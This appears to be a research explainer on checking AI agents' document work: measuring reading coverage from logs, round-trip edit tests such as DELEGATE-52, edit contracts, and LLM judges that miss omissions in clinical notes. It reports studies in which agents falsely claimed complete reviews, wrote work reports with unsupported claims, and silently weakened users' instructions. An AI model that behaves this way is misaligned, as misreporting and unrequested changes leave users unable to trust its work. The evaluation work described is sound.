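In 99 of its 100 runs, Opus 5.5 divided the documents into batches and gave each batch to a *sub-agent*, a separate model session that does part of the work and reports back. It used a median of 56.5 sub-agents. To save money, the researchers limited the sub-agents to Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, so Opus might do better with stronger sub-agents.

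On the statements and passages, Opus made 179 batches, and the sub-agents labeled every pair. This raised recall to 80%, but Opus merged their answers less well. The sub-agents marked 5,161 pairs as uncertain contradictions. Opus looked at 30 of these, judged about 23 (77%) to be real, and kept all 5,161. According to the answer key, only 26% were real. Keeping them raised recall from 68.0% to 79.7% and cut precision from 67.5% to 54.9%. Errors in the key may account for some of the gap between 77% and 26%, but 30 pairs was a small sample for deciding whether to keep 5,161.

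Instructions to sub-agents can also introduce errors. In a run on the clinical texts, Opus told its sub-agents that perhaps half the texts contained a mistake, when the true share was 3.8%. It later ran a second pass with new sub-agents and told them the share was unknown. The final list included 85 texts that the answer key counts as correct, and both passes had flagged 71 of them. Two readings by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers.

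Opus did not always have its sub-agents read everything. To find articles about particular drug reactions, it first searched for keywords, then sent the sub-agents excerpts and asked how likely each article was to qualify. In one run, 196 of the 232 missed answers had passed the keyword search but scored below a cutoff that Opus had chosen. One of these articles had 18 sentences that mentioned the reaction, but the sub-agent received only the first seven. It never saw the passage that discussed a drug as a possible cause.

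### Measuring coverage from the log

Whatever an agent reads reaches it as *tool output*, such as the text of a file it opened or the lines that a search printed. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage by looking for pieces of each document in those outputs:

1. Convert the document to lower case, remove its identifier, and list every sequence of five consecutive words within a line. Count a line of two to four words as one sequence.
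2. Keep only the sequences that occur in no other document.
3. Collect all the tool outputs from the run, together with the text sent to sub-agents and the outputs of their tools. Leave out the agent's own messages, commands and reasoning, because the model wrote those itself.
4. Calculate the document's exposure:

exposure = unique sequences found in the collected text ÷ all unique sequences in the document

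A document counted as "never shown" if its exposure was zero and "mostly shown" if it was at least 50%. Suppose a contract has 400 unique sequences. If the agent printed the whole file, exposure is 100%. If a keyword search printed only one twelve-word line, which contains eight sequences, exposure is 2%. If the agent only listed the file's name, exposure is zero.

In GPT-6.1-Sol's run on the full set of statements and passages, 98.9% of the pairs were never shown to the model, yet 1,523 of its 2,057 correct answers came from those unread pairs. Unread material is still the place to look for omissions, since on three of the collections, between 84% and 98% of the targets that the Codex agents missed were never shown to them. When a target was mostly shown, agents returned it 91% of the time. That figure probably slightly overstates the benefit of reading, because the agents tended to open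 documents that their rules had already picked out.

A run with good coverage can still have many omissions. The Opus run with 179 batches missed 2,359 contradictions, and 2,345 of them had been mostly shown to a sub-agent, which read and misjudged them. A coverage log would have revealed almost none of these omissions.

Users can repeat this measurement because the agent software keeps the necessary files. According to Anthropic's documentation page *claude directory*, Claude Code writes anything that passes through a tool to a plain-text transcript on the user's computer. By default it deletes transcripts after 30 days, so anyone who may want to check coverage later would need to copy them before then. *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* shows that sub-agents have their own files in a separate folder. Leaving these out would badly distort the result, because across the 100 Opus runs, 79%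 of documents were mostly shown to the sub-agents and only 1% to Opus itself. For Codex, *Codex CLI Session History* (2026) describes session files that also contain the tool outputs.

A language model can write the short script needed for the matching. It is worth testing the script on one document the agent certainly opened and one it certainly did not. Documents with identical text have no unique sequences, so the script should list them separately instead of counting them as unread. Log entries can also be lost, which would make coverage look lower than it was.

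The most useful result is the list of documents that were never shown to the agent. The user can have a model read them, or examine a random sample of them to estimate how many targets they contain.

### What agents say about their own coverage

An agent's own account of how much it read is poor evidence, though asking for it is easier. Zhang and colleagues read the final message of every run. In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the agent never acknowledged there that its search might be incomplete. In one of the other 16, it stated that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. Opus 5.5 acknowledged that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned some limitation of its method in another 27.

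Opus also had the highest recall. A user who preferred a list without caveats would therefore usually have chosen a less complete one.

The instructions in that experiment required only an answer file, so an agent that didn't report how much it had read was still following them. In contrast, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security flaws, and told them to report the scope of their review. Each task had between 100 and 519 files, few enough for every model to hold them all in its working memory at once.

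Their coverage measure is simpler than matching five-word sequences. A file counts as read if the tool outputs contain at least one line that appears in no other file. Even by this generous standard, 67.9% of 1,140 runs left at least one file unread. Another model compared the agents' reports with the measured coverage and classified 80.4% of the incomplete runs as misleading, because the report either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not disclose the gap (27.5%).

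Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Even among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so a user should measure the share of each file that was read as well as the number of files opened.

In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required sub-agents in half of 1,200 runs and banned them in the rest. Requiring them reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, but the number of misleading ones fell from about 276 to 183.

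These rates may be higher than in ordinary use. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. But false reports are also common in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a related set of cases, where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted the error, the most common fault was overstating how far the task had succeeded.

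### Reading everything with a cheaper model

In the GPT-6 Luna baseline, a program sends the model every document, in batches of up to 20, and the model judges each one. Because the model doesn't choose what to read, a reviewer can check coverage by confirming that every batch ran and returned an answer, without having to work out from a log which documents were read.

It achieved 80.8% recall for $29, while Opus 5.5 achieved 81.9% for $317. Opus processed 2.56 times as many tokens as the collections contained, compared with 1.61 times as many for the baseline and less than a tenth as many for the Codex agents. Opus processed more than the baseline because its sub-agents also read instructions, wrote reports and, in some runs, made second passes.

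The baseline's weakness was its precision of 43.5%. More than half of what it returned was wrong according to the answer key, and its F1 was the lowest of the four. Low precision matters less if a stronger model or a person then checks the results. In a collection of 10,000 documents with 400 targets, the baseline, at its average precision and recall, would return about 743 documents, including 323 targets. The checker would then read 743 documents instead of 10,000. Zhang and colleagues recommend a second stage of this kind but do not report a test of it, and it could not recover the 77 targets that the first stage missed.

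Reading everything also works much better for some questions than others. The baseline found 94% of the clinical trials in which a treatment reduced some outcome, but only 56% of the court passages that wrongly summarized an earlier case. Opus found 34% of those passages. The researchers ran the baseline on one half of each collection, rather than ten different halves, so its scores are less certain than the agents' scores.

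This baseline looks like the better starting point for a search where missing a document would be a serious problem. It is cheap enough that a user could run it even after an agent has produced a list, then check the documents that only the baseline returned.

### Errors in the answer key

All of these scores depend on labels that Zhang and colleagues inherited from earlier datasets. To check the labels, they had another model, GPT-6.2-Sol, judge 1,000 documents that agents had returned but the labels counted as wrong. It decided that the label was at fault in 58.5% of cases. The share was 95% for one collection of factual claims and zero for the court citations.

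If those verdicts are right, the agents were considerably more precise than they appear. For Opus, 52% of the supposed false positives were labeling errors, and correcting for them would raise its precision from 61% to about 81%. The 81% figure is only a rough calculation from averages, and the verdicts come from a language model that could make the same mistakes as the agents.

The effect on recall is unclear. The review did not cover the targets that agents missed, some of which may be mislabeled. There may also be real targets that neither the answer key nor any agent identified. The finding that recall falls on larger collections is more reliable, because the researchers used the same labels at every size.

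### Complete lists with incorrect rows

If the user wants a table, an agent must find the right items and also fill in the details of each one. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested twenty agents on filling 228 tables from Korean websites. One task was to list who was elected head of each of 17 provinces in two rounds of local elections, giving 34 rows with details such as the winner's party, age and share of the vote.

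Jeong scored the tables at several levels. *Item-F1* measures only whether the table has the right rows, identified here by province and election. *Row-F1* counts a row as correct only if every value in it is also right. *Table success* is the share of tables with no errors. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model that had the best Row-F1, scored 92.8% for items and 53.7% for rows, and got 19.3% of tables entirely right.

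A row is correct only if every value in it is correct, so a modest error rate per value is enough to produce this gap. If each row had five independent values, each 90% likely to be right, only 59% of rows would be entirely correct. Accordingly, tables with more columns were harder, but tables with more rows were not. In the three models examined more closely, free-text values were wrong most often and dates least often.

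The item scores are much higher than in the searches of document collections, probably because the sets were small and clearly bounded. No table had more than 46 rows, and the number of provinces in Korea is easy to look up, whereas there is no list of the contradictions in 290,956 passages.

Models that searched more did not produce better tables. Qwen3.6-35B made 66 tool calls per table and had nearly the lowest Row-F1, while GPT-5.5 made 33. This compares different models, so a single model might still improve if it searched for longer.

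An automated process produced Jeong's answer tables. A second agent listed the rows again, another pass looked up the values in a different source, and a native speaker reviewed a sample. Some answers may still be wrong, or may become outdated as websites change. Strict matching of values explains little of the gap. When a language model reviewed the rejected values for nine of the agents and accepted different spellings of the same answer, Row-F1 rose by at most 4.9 points.

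## Documents split, converted and rejoined: the DELEGATE-52 experiment

A correct table can pick up errors when a model sorts it, splits it into several files or converts it to another format. If the model writes the contents out again, it can drop a record, add one or change a value. DELEGATE-52, an experiment that researchers at Microsoft published in April 2026, measured how much damage such edits do.

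Scoring an edit normally requires someone to prepare the correct result by hand. The experiment avoided this with a *round trip*, in which a model makes an edit, then edits the result to reverse the change, and a program compares the final document with the original. Machine translation researchers had already used the same idea, translating a text into another language and back.

### A ledger there and back

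One of the documents is an accounting ledger. The model is instructed to split it into a separate file for each expense category, then to merge those files into one ledger in date order. It does the merge in a fresh session, with the category files but without the original ledger, so it can't copy the original. The model isn't told that the merge reverses the split.

Some edits destroy information needed to undo them. For instance, rearranging a report's sections loses their original order, so the model is also instructed to record that order in a separate file.

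In the made-up ledger below, the round trip has gone badly.

| Date | Item | Original | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Printer paper | £42.50 | £42.50 |
| 5 March | Train fare | £68.00 | £86.00 |
| 9 March | Hotel | £120.00 | – |
| 12 March | Stamps | £15.20 | £15.2 |
| 14 March | Taxi | – | £12.00 |

The train fare has an altered value, the hotel is a dropped record and the taxi is an invented one. There were four entries both before and after, so counting them would not reveal these errors.

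If M stands for one request to the model, the procedure is:

edited document = M(original, forward instruction)

rebuilt document = M(edited document, reverse instruction)

reconstruction score = similarity(original, rebuilt document)

The score runs from 0 to 100%. A perfect model would return the original document after every round trip, so the researchers could run the trips in sequence, each using a different pair of edits and starting from the previous trip's output. They compared every result with the original, so the score included any errors that had accumulated.

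### Comparing contents instead of text

The similarity measure has to penalize harmful changes but not harmless ones. In a recipe, 200 g and 0.2 kg are the same amount, while 800 g would ruin the dish. Comparing the text character by character rates the harmful change as smaller, because turning "200 g" into "800 g" takes one edit and turning it into "0.2 kg" takes four.

For each kind of document, the researchers therefore wrote a *parser*, a program that breaks a file into its meaningful parts. A recipe parser extracts the ingredients, amounts and steps, and converts the amounts to common units before comparing them. A parser for the ledger above would treat £15.20 and £15.2 as equal.

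The DELEGATE-52 researchers tested each parser by deliberately deleting parts of a document. If they removed K of its N blocks, the score had to be at most 1 − K/N. For example, removing 5 of 50 entries had to give a score of 90% or less. An untouched document had to score exactly 100%.

Writing 52 parsers was a lot of work, so the researchers also tested whether ready-made measures would have been good enough. They compared each measure's scores with the parsers' scores on 9,851 rebuilt documents, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the documents in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original were the most interesting, because large losses are obvious without a measure.

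On those, measures that compare the text directly had a correlation of about 0.40. An *LLM judge*, a language model that reviews another model's output, did best at 0.47. The judge, GPT-5.4, rated how closely the two versions matched in meaning and cost roughly $4 to $5 per thousand ratings.

Text measures tended to score harmless rewording too low. The judge tended to score documents too high, because a document with a few serious errors still looks much like the original. The parsers are the reference for these correlations, so any parser mistakes would make the other measures look worse than they are. But when the researchers inspected low-scoring documents by hand, they consistently found real losses or errors.

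### How much of each document survived

The experiment used 310 "work environments" in 52 domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment had a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and related files that the model did not need. Nineteen models each went through ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

The table gives results for the three best models and for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from November 2024. A "severe drop" is a loss of at least 10 percentage points in a single round trip.

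| Model | Score after ten round trips | Runs with a severe drop in the first round trip | Runs with a severe drop by the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7% | 77.2% | 96.4% |

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip, which might have seemed good enough to a user who stopped testing there. When the researchers extended some runs to 50 round trips, its score fell to 58.7% and was still declining, though more slowly.

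Python programs were the exception, losing less than 1% on average, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. One likely reason is that developers can train models on programming tasks that a computer marks automatically. Tables and ledgers don't seem to share this advantage. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, structured records averaged 91.5%, compared with 97.3% for science and engineering files.

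GPT-5.4 scored much lower on larger documents. The researchers made versions of five list-like documents, including a ledger and a spreadsheet, at sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, and gave the model the same edits at every size. After ten round trips it scored 91.4% on the smallest versions and 59.9% on the largest. This matters for curated data because even 10,000 tokens hold only a few hundred short records. Five documents are a small sample, but the result is a good reason to process a long table in batches. Removing the unneeded files also raised GPT-5.4's final score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%.

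### Few steps, large losses

Severe drops accounted for 80 to 98% of the total loss, depending on the model. Many round trips returned the document almost intact, and then one did serious damage. About 62% of Gemini's runs had no severe drop. An average score of 80.9% therefore doesn't mean a typical document lost about a fifth of its content.

This pattern is a reason to check after every edit. If a user compares versions each time and keeps the last good copy, they only have to repeat the one step that went wrong. If they check only at the end, they may have to redo the whole series, and later edits may have built on the damage.

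The researchers also estimated how much of the loss came from missing content and how much from wrong content. For 38 domains, they counted the elements in each document before and after, such as ledger entries, and calculated:

share present = elements in the rebuilt document ÷ elements in the original (at most 1)

deletion = 1 − share present

corruption = share present − reconstruction score

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 80%, 5 of the 20 lost points count as deletion and the other 15 as corruption. By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73% of the damage in GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22 to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a shrinking file is a poor warning sign with stronger models.

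Like any row count, this calculation can miss a dropped entry if the model also invented one. A second analysis, which labeled individual failures by type instead of relying on counts, classed 28 to 43% of them as deletions, with Claude Opus 4.6 lowest. Both analyses suggest that when strong models fail, they mostly keep the entry but get its contents wrong, though the exact split is uncertain.

### Tools, verification and newer models

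In the main experiment, the model received the files in its prompt and wrote out the edited versions. The researchers also tested four GPT models with a basic *harness*, the software that supplies a model with tools and runs it in a loop until it finishes. With it, the models could read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four scored 3 to 9 points lower with the tools than without them. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

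This is surprising, because a short program can sort or split rows without retyping any of them. The models could run code but didn't always do so. GPT-5.4 divided its edits almost evenly between running code and writing the files itself.

The experiment drew enough attention that the researchers published a clarification in May 2026. They described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool with little human checking between steps, not as a measure of overall ability or user satisfaction. They added that their harness did not represent production software, which can reduce the damage with verification loops and tools built for specific file types.

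That caution about the harness seems justified. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared the same models in different harnesses. On a test called LOCA-Bench, Kimi K2.7 scored 8.33 in one harness and 54.00 in Codex. The DELEGATE-52 result comes from one simple set of tools, so users of Codex or Claude Code can't assume it applies to them.

The newest model in the published results dates from March 2026. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before that, so today's models probably lose less, but we can't tell how much less from these scores.

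Newer models can still depart from what a user asked for. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms, and counted how often they silently weakened or altered the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of requests and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. AlShikh did not test round trips, and softening a contract term is a different kind of error from miscopying a price, but both change a document without telling the person who relies on it.

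### Running the test on other data

Anyone with a table and a model can run a round trip:

1. Save an untouched copy, and make sure every record has an identifier.
2. Ask the model for the edit, and check that it actually made the change.
3. Start a new session with only the edited files, and ask for the reverse edit.
4. Have a program parse the original and the rebuilt file, convert dates, units and amounts to a standard form, and match records by identifier.
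5. List the missing records, the extra records and the altered values separately.

The separate lists are more useful than a single score because they show the user what to fix. A model can write the comparison program, which then gives the same result every time it runs. The user should also compare control totals, which takes almost no extra work.

The reverse edit is often unnecessary. If a model has split a ledger by category, every original entry should appear in exactly one of the new files. A program can stack those files and compare them with the original. This *parsed comparison* checks the files the user will keep rather than a rebuilt copy that will be thrown away. A round trip is more useful when the new form is hard to compare with the old one, as when a model turns a table into prose. It can also test a model on sample data before the user trusts it with the real files.

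One successful trial proves little, because severe failures are rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed badly in 6.5% of its first round trips. At that rate, a user would need about 45 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.935⁴⁵). The trials should also use different edits. GPT-5.4's final score was 87.1% when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times, compared with 66.9% on the same documents when the edits varied.

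The comparison program needs a test too. *DocOps* (2026), which measures how well agents edit documents, planted known errors in files to see whether its checker would find them. A user can do the same in a few minutes by deleting one row, adding another, changing a price and swapping two values, then checking that the program reports all four changes.

Formatted documents need a parser that reads the file's structure as well as its words. *WordEval* (2026), a test of editing in Microsoft Word, was designed to expose failures that comparing the visible text or looking at a screenshot would miss.

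### What a round trip misses

A poor edit can still get a perfect score if it is easy to reverse. If the model files the train fare under office supplies, for example, merging the files by date still puts it back in the right place. A model that returned the ledger unchanged both times would also score 100%.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps to check for this kind of shortcut. The models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, but only part of it in 16.7%. These partial attempts probably made the reverse edit easier and the final score too high. A user can guard against this by reading a sample of the edited files.

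A low score is also ambiguous, because the category files could be perfect and the errors could have been introduced when they were merged. A user who keeps the category files can compare them with the original to see which step caused the damage.

The method also works only on reversible edits. It can't test summarizing or removing duplicate records, because the result no longer contains everything in the original.

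A round trip also doesn't test whether the original was right. If a model invented a contract when it first built a table, a faithful round trip will return the invented contract, so the user still needs to check the table against its sources.

### Allowing only the intended change

When an edit should touch only a few lines, software can block changes to the rest. In *REVGUARD*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns an instruction into a "contract" before any editing starts. The contract specifies the version of the document that the model read, the files it may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the passages that must remain. One language model drafts the contract and another reviews it. Ordinary software then enforces it, and the model doing the editing cannot loosen the terms.

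The software first previews the edit and checks it against the contract. It then saves exactly the version it checked, and only if nobody has changed the document in the meantime. Without this last condition, a model could overwrite corrections that a colleague made after the model read the file.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 30 small edits to documents in LaTeX, a typesetting format. They planted faults during editing, such as the removal of a protected passage, and counted how many reached the saved document. Three models made each edit twice, for 180 attempts per method.

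| Method | Edits completed correctly | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Model replaces a passage, no contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

(One attempt at rewriting the whole file never produced a result.)

Git, the version-control software that most programmers use, handled all 36 attempts in which the only difficulty was that someone else had changed the document. Across the full test it merged 176 edits without reporting a conflict, but 123 planted faults got through because Git checks whether two sets of changes overlap, not whether anyone asked for them. The second model's review did not increase the number of completed edits here, and the two contract methods tied at 46 in an earlier test of 48 attempts, so the protection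 seems to come mainly from the fixed rules.

The same approach would suit small corrections to a table. To fix 12 prices, a contract could allow changes to one file, limit them to 24 lines (each correction removes a line and adds one) and require every other row to remain. The contract would not stop the model from entering a wrong price on a line it was allowed to change. It would also help little in splitting a ledger, where every row has to move and only comparing the contents can show whether they all arrived.

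## Missing facts in clinical notes: whether a second AI model notices

A program can compare two ledgers entry by entry, but it can't easily compare a doctor's conversation with the note about it, because the note uses different words and deliberately omits much of the conversation. For material like this, many people ask an LLM judge to compare the source with the output and report errors. A review often costs a few cents or less, so a user can afford one for every document. A judge can replace a human checker only if it finds missing facts as well as wrong ones.

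### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench* (June 2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues tested 14 models on a simple version of this task. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer programs. Each model received the original and the shortened text and had to list the missing lines.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on program changes. Added lines were far easier to find than missing ones. Three models each scored about 99.5% at finding Harry Potter lines added to the poems, but between 30% and 74% at finding lines deleted from them.

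Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the pieces of text in its input. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no text to weigh. They tested this by putting a placeholder, such as "missing line", wherever they had deleted something. F1 rose by an average of 35.7% relative to the score without placeholders.

That result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Placeholders also show where to look and how many lines to list, which would help the model under almost any explanation. Users can't add placeholders themselves, because they would have to find the gaps first.

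The models are now old, and a short program could solve all of these tasks by listing the lines that appear in only one text. The task is harder when the source and output share few exact words.

### How often AI scribes fail

An *AI scribe* listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which a clinician then checks and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations involved actors, simulations or scripts rather than real patients.

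A language model made twelve passes over the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 remaining findings affected 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes were affected.

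Some inventions were serious, such as the physical examinations that two products described in notes of telephone calls. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors and affected 15.4% of the notes. In earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

Differences in reviewing standards could explain much of that gap. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 of the candidates, it upheld 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Readers therefore can't learn much from a judge's error count unless they know which instruction the judge was given.

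A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings that met the strict standard, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the physician also reviewed nine rejected candidates that the models had rated important and thought all nine were genuine failures, so the standard evidently excluded some real errors.

### Notes with one known error

The census can't show how many errors a judge misses, because models decided what counted as an error. Measuring that requires knowing in advance what is wrong with each note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), a companion study, built 500 pairs of notes for this purpose, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The main test used 495 pairs, 293 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact.

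A model-run audit found at least one significant discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 clinicians' notes it examined, so the researchers could not treat the existing notes as correct. Instead, they had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, had other models audit the list, and then repaired the clinicians' notes to match. On consultations that already had human-written fact lists, the extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts.

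Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place, so deleting one sentence often left the information elsewhere. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification, and the researchers discarded the rest. They also deliberately made some notes that kept part of the fact or a full restatement of it.

They scored the judges in two ways. The first compares the two notes in a pair:

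paired discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

A judge that guesses gets 0.5. In ordinary use nobody has a clean copy to compare with, so the second method looks at each note alone:

detection rate = flagged notes with an omission ÷ all notes with an omission

false-alarm rate = flagged clean notes ÷ all clean notes

A detection rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. A judge that flags 40% of flawed notes and 40% of clean ones does no better than picking notes at random.

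### Eight ways to ask

Fox and colleagues built eight judges from one GPT model by combining three choices, each with two options. They prompted every judge to check whether the transcript supported the note, and prompted half of them to also check whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

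The eight judges had a paired discrimination of 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The table shows four of the judges.

| What the judge checked and how | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
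| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Of these four judges, the second detected the most omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the clean notes. The last judge had the best paired score of all eight, but it flagged incomplete notes barely more often than clean ones.

### Why rewording and voting failed

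An output-to-source check gives the judge a specific sentence to look for in the transcript, but asking whether anything is missing does not. Asking more insistently mostly makes the judge more likely to report omissions, so detection and false alarms rise together.

Voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Using eight answers instead of one raised the paired score on omissions by 0.036 on average.

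Fox and colleagues' company, Composo, which sells evaluation tools, was already using a judge whose prompt stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting that statement did not help, but adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1%, above the 10% limit the researchers had set for practical use.

They also tried GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its best prompt for an ordinary judge improved the paired score by only 0.004 on consultations it had not used in the search.

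These judges had reasoning switched off, so they answered without first working through the problem in writing. On a smaller set of notes, switching reasoning on raised one ordinary judge's paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. It also improved the judging of added and altered content, so the gap remained.

With an ordinary scoring prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the GPT model, detecting 19.9% of the omissions with 2.1% false alarms. Its paired score was still lower on omissions (0.683) than on added or altered content (0.961). Newer models may detect more, but users would have to test them.

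### List the facts, then check each

The approach that worked best replaces the open question with many small ones. It is a source-to-output check in which models do the reading:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts. On average it found 39.
2. A second model removes facts that are duplicated or that the transcript doesn't support. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
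3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there. One question might be whether the note records the patient's clindamycin allergy.
4. A model looks again for any fact that the judge marked absent.
5. The program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

This pipeline detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. It detected 39.7% of the omissions that the researchers had graded as critical. Each flag identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it without rereading the whole transcript.

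The last step, using the verdicts to decide whether to flag a note, affects how many omissions are detected. One missing fact in a list of 38 barely changes the average. In a smaller set of notes, the clean notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts and the notes with omissions contained 92.9%. Averaging the verdicts and flagging low scores detected 7.6% of omissions in this set, while flagging any absent critical fact detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

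Grading the facts is also essential. Fox and colleagues tried a simpler version that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that missed one. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, because no sensible note includes everything said in the consultation.

A single prompt can carry out much the same procedure. GEPA had earlier produced a prompt for listing the transcript's facts and checking each in turn, but the judge needed reasoning switched on to do this properly. The researchers flagged any note that scored below a perfect 10 in at least two of three runs, which detected 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms. This method cost about $0.05 a note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline, but it gives only a low score, without an explanation.

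Even these better methods miss most omissions. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes and 154 of them have an omission, the same share as in the census. At its test rates, the pipeline would flag about 38 of those 154 notes, along with 23 complete ones, so a flag is well worth following up. But 116 of the 939 notes it passed would still have an omission. That is 12%, compared with 15% before the check, so a pass is very weak evidence that a note is complete.

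The test may favour the pipeline, because the researchers built it in much the same way the pipeline works, by listing facts from a transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that the simpler version, which used different prompts and had the judge's own model list the facts, gave similar paired scores. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which answer came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was one of the researchers, and ten notes is a small sample.

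Like any source-to-output check, the pipeline is poor at finding invented content. Its paired score on added or altered content was 0.661, lower than the score of any of the eight ordinary judges, so it is worth running an ordinary judge as well.

### A fact in the wrong place

Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might omit an examination finding from the examination section but mention it when explaining the diagnosis. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

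These notes are arguably still complete, since a careful reader could find the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a clinician who looked only in the usual section would miss it.

Tables have the same problem. If a model puts a contract's price in a comments column and leaves the price column blank, a judge that checks whether the row mentions the price will approve the row, but anyone adding up the price column will miss that contract. The judge should check each field separately. Fox and colleagues similarly proposed checking notes section by section but did not test it.

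### Real notes and human reviewers

The rates were very different on notes from real products. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no errors identified in the census. The pipeline detected 51.7% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 22.4% of the others. The single prompt detected 85.1% of the notes with omissions and flagged 44.2% of the others.

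Some of those false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed because its criteria were too strict. Real notes also leave out more than carefully repaired ones, so few receive a perfect 10. When the researchers lowered the score that triggered a flag, the single prompt detected 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms. Users would need to set this threshold using their own documents.

People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they cite an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of factual errors. In another study they cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Because the tasks were different, these figures can't be used to rank people against models. They suggest that human reviewers don't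 share the AI judges' particular difficulty with missing content, though a single human reading still misses many omissions.

### Judges that trust an incomplete register

Giving a judge more information can make it perform worse. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (November 2026), Shah, Kakade and Patel tested whether judges could spot an answer that cited an outdated document. They used 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. They gave each judge the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, from which it could infer the replacement. In some runs they also gave it the relevant line from a register of replacements.

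With a correct register, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. An ordinary lookup would have caught all of them, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' ability. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the register, so 24 of the old standards appeared to still be in force.

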